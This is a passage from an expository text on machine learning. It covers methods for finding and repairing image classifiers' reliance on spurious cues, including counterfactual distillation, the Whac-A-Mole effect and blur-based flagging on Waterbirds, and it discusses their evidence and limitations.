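The repair clearly helped with white, sitting teddy bears. The improvement on overlapping slices suggests that several of HiBug2's slices can come from the same weakness, so its count of 1,086 error slices is not a count of separate faults.

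But the experiment does not show that whiteness or sitting caused the errors. All 20 new pictures were of teddy bears, so the network may simply have become more likely to predict "teddy bear". That would fix many of the errors in the slice and could also produce new errors on real bears. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to overfitting. Training another copy of the network on 20 pictures of brown or standing teddy bears would help distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues did include a comparison in their larger repair of the same bear classifier, where randomly chosen images produced more than half of the improvement.

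### Counterfactual distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation repairs a classifier with edited pictures. It edits each training picture until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If an unsmiling face has only gained a bolder watermark, the teacher says it is still unsmiling, and the method adds the picture to the training data with its original label. If the mouth has changed to a smile, the method discards the picture. The added pictures mostly show combinations that were rare in the original data, such as unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.

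The teacher never has to name the watermark or sort pictures into groups. Delzer and Bender tested the method on the five tasks they had used for SpRAy. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after one round.

| Task | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% → 88.3% | 12.0% → 78.0% |
| Smiling or not | 7.3% → 51.2% | 1.0% → 84.4% |
| Blond hair or not | 38.2% → 52.1% | 40.6% → 67.9% |
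| Cancer in tissue | 9.2% → 45.9% | 42.1% → 36.2% |
| Growth stage of a follicle | 48.1% → 66.7% | (one dataset only) |

The method had the highest accuracy averaged over groups on six of these nine datasets, even though the four competing methods received correct group labels. But it also had help from its teacher, a second network trained on balanced data, in which the cue no longer predicted the class. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. Even with this help, worst-group accuracy fell on the second tissue dataset.

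This is better evidence about causes than the teddy bear experiment, because the edits show what the classifier responds to. The method also has a built-in check, the share of edits where the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the classifier stops relying on the watermark, making the watermark bolder will no longer change the classifier's label, so this share should rise.

### Fixing one cue can strengthen another

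A repair that removes one spurious cue can also make the network rely more on another. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of pictures of city cars and country cars in which both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Correction methods that targeted one of these cues often made networks rely more on the other.

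This can happen because a model can lower its training loss by using any cue that helps predict the label. Suppose that the background and a second object each match the car in 95% of the pictures, and a developer adds enough pictures to make the background useless as a clue. The second object may still match the car 95% of the time and be easier to learn than the car's shape. If the developer then tests only for reliance on the background, the repair will appear to have worked, and the test will miss any reliance on the second object.

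Delzer and Bender note that counterfactual distillation could in theory correct several cues at once, because it can make a separate edit for each. Their experiments dealt with only one cue at a time.

### Repair without naming the cue

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a repair can work even if nobody identifies the cue. The method builds on the idea that networks memorise the exceptions to a spurious rule. It blurs each training image enough to destroy fine detail but not the overall shapes and colours. If the network's label changes, the method flags the image as probably memorised.

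On Waterbirds, the blur changed the network's label for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network on flagged and unflagged images equally often within each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the retraining used the true group labels.

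Only 169 of the 462 flagged images showed a bird on a mismatched background, so looking through them for a common theme would have been a poor way to explain the problem. Giving them all extra weight still worked as a repair, because the mismatched images made the background a less reliable guide and the ordinary ones did little harm. A rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anyone has correctly described the cause.

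The result comes from one training run per method on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other strengths of blur. Waterbirds may also suit the method unusually well, since blurring leaves a lake recognisable but may obscure a bird's beak. If the spurious cue were a fine detail, such as the lettering on an X-ray marker, blurring would erase it, and the method might flag the ordinary images instead of the exceptions.
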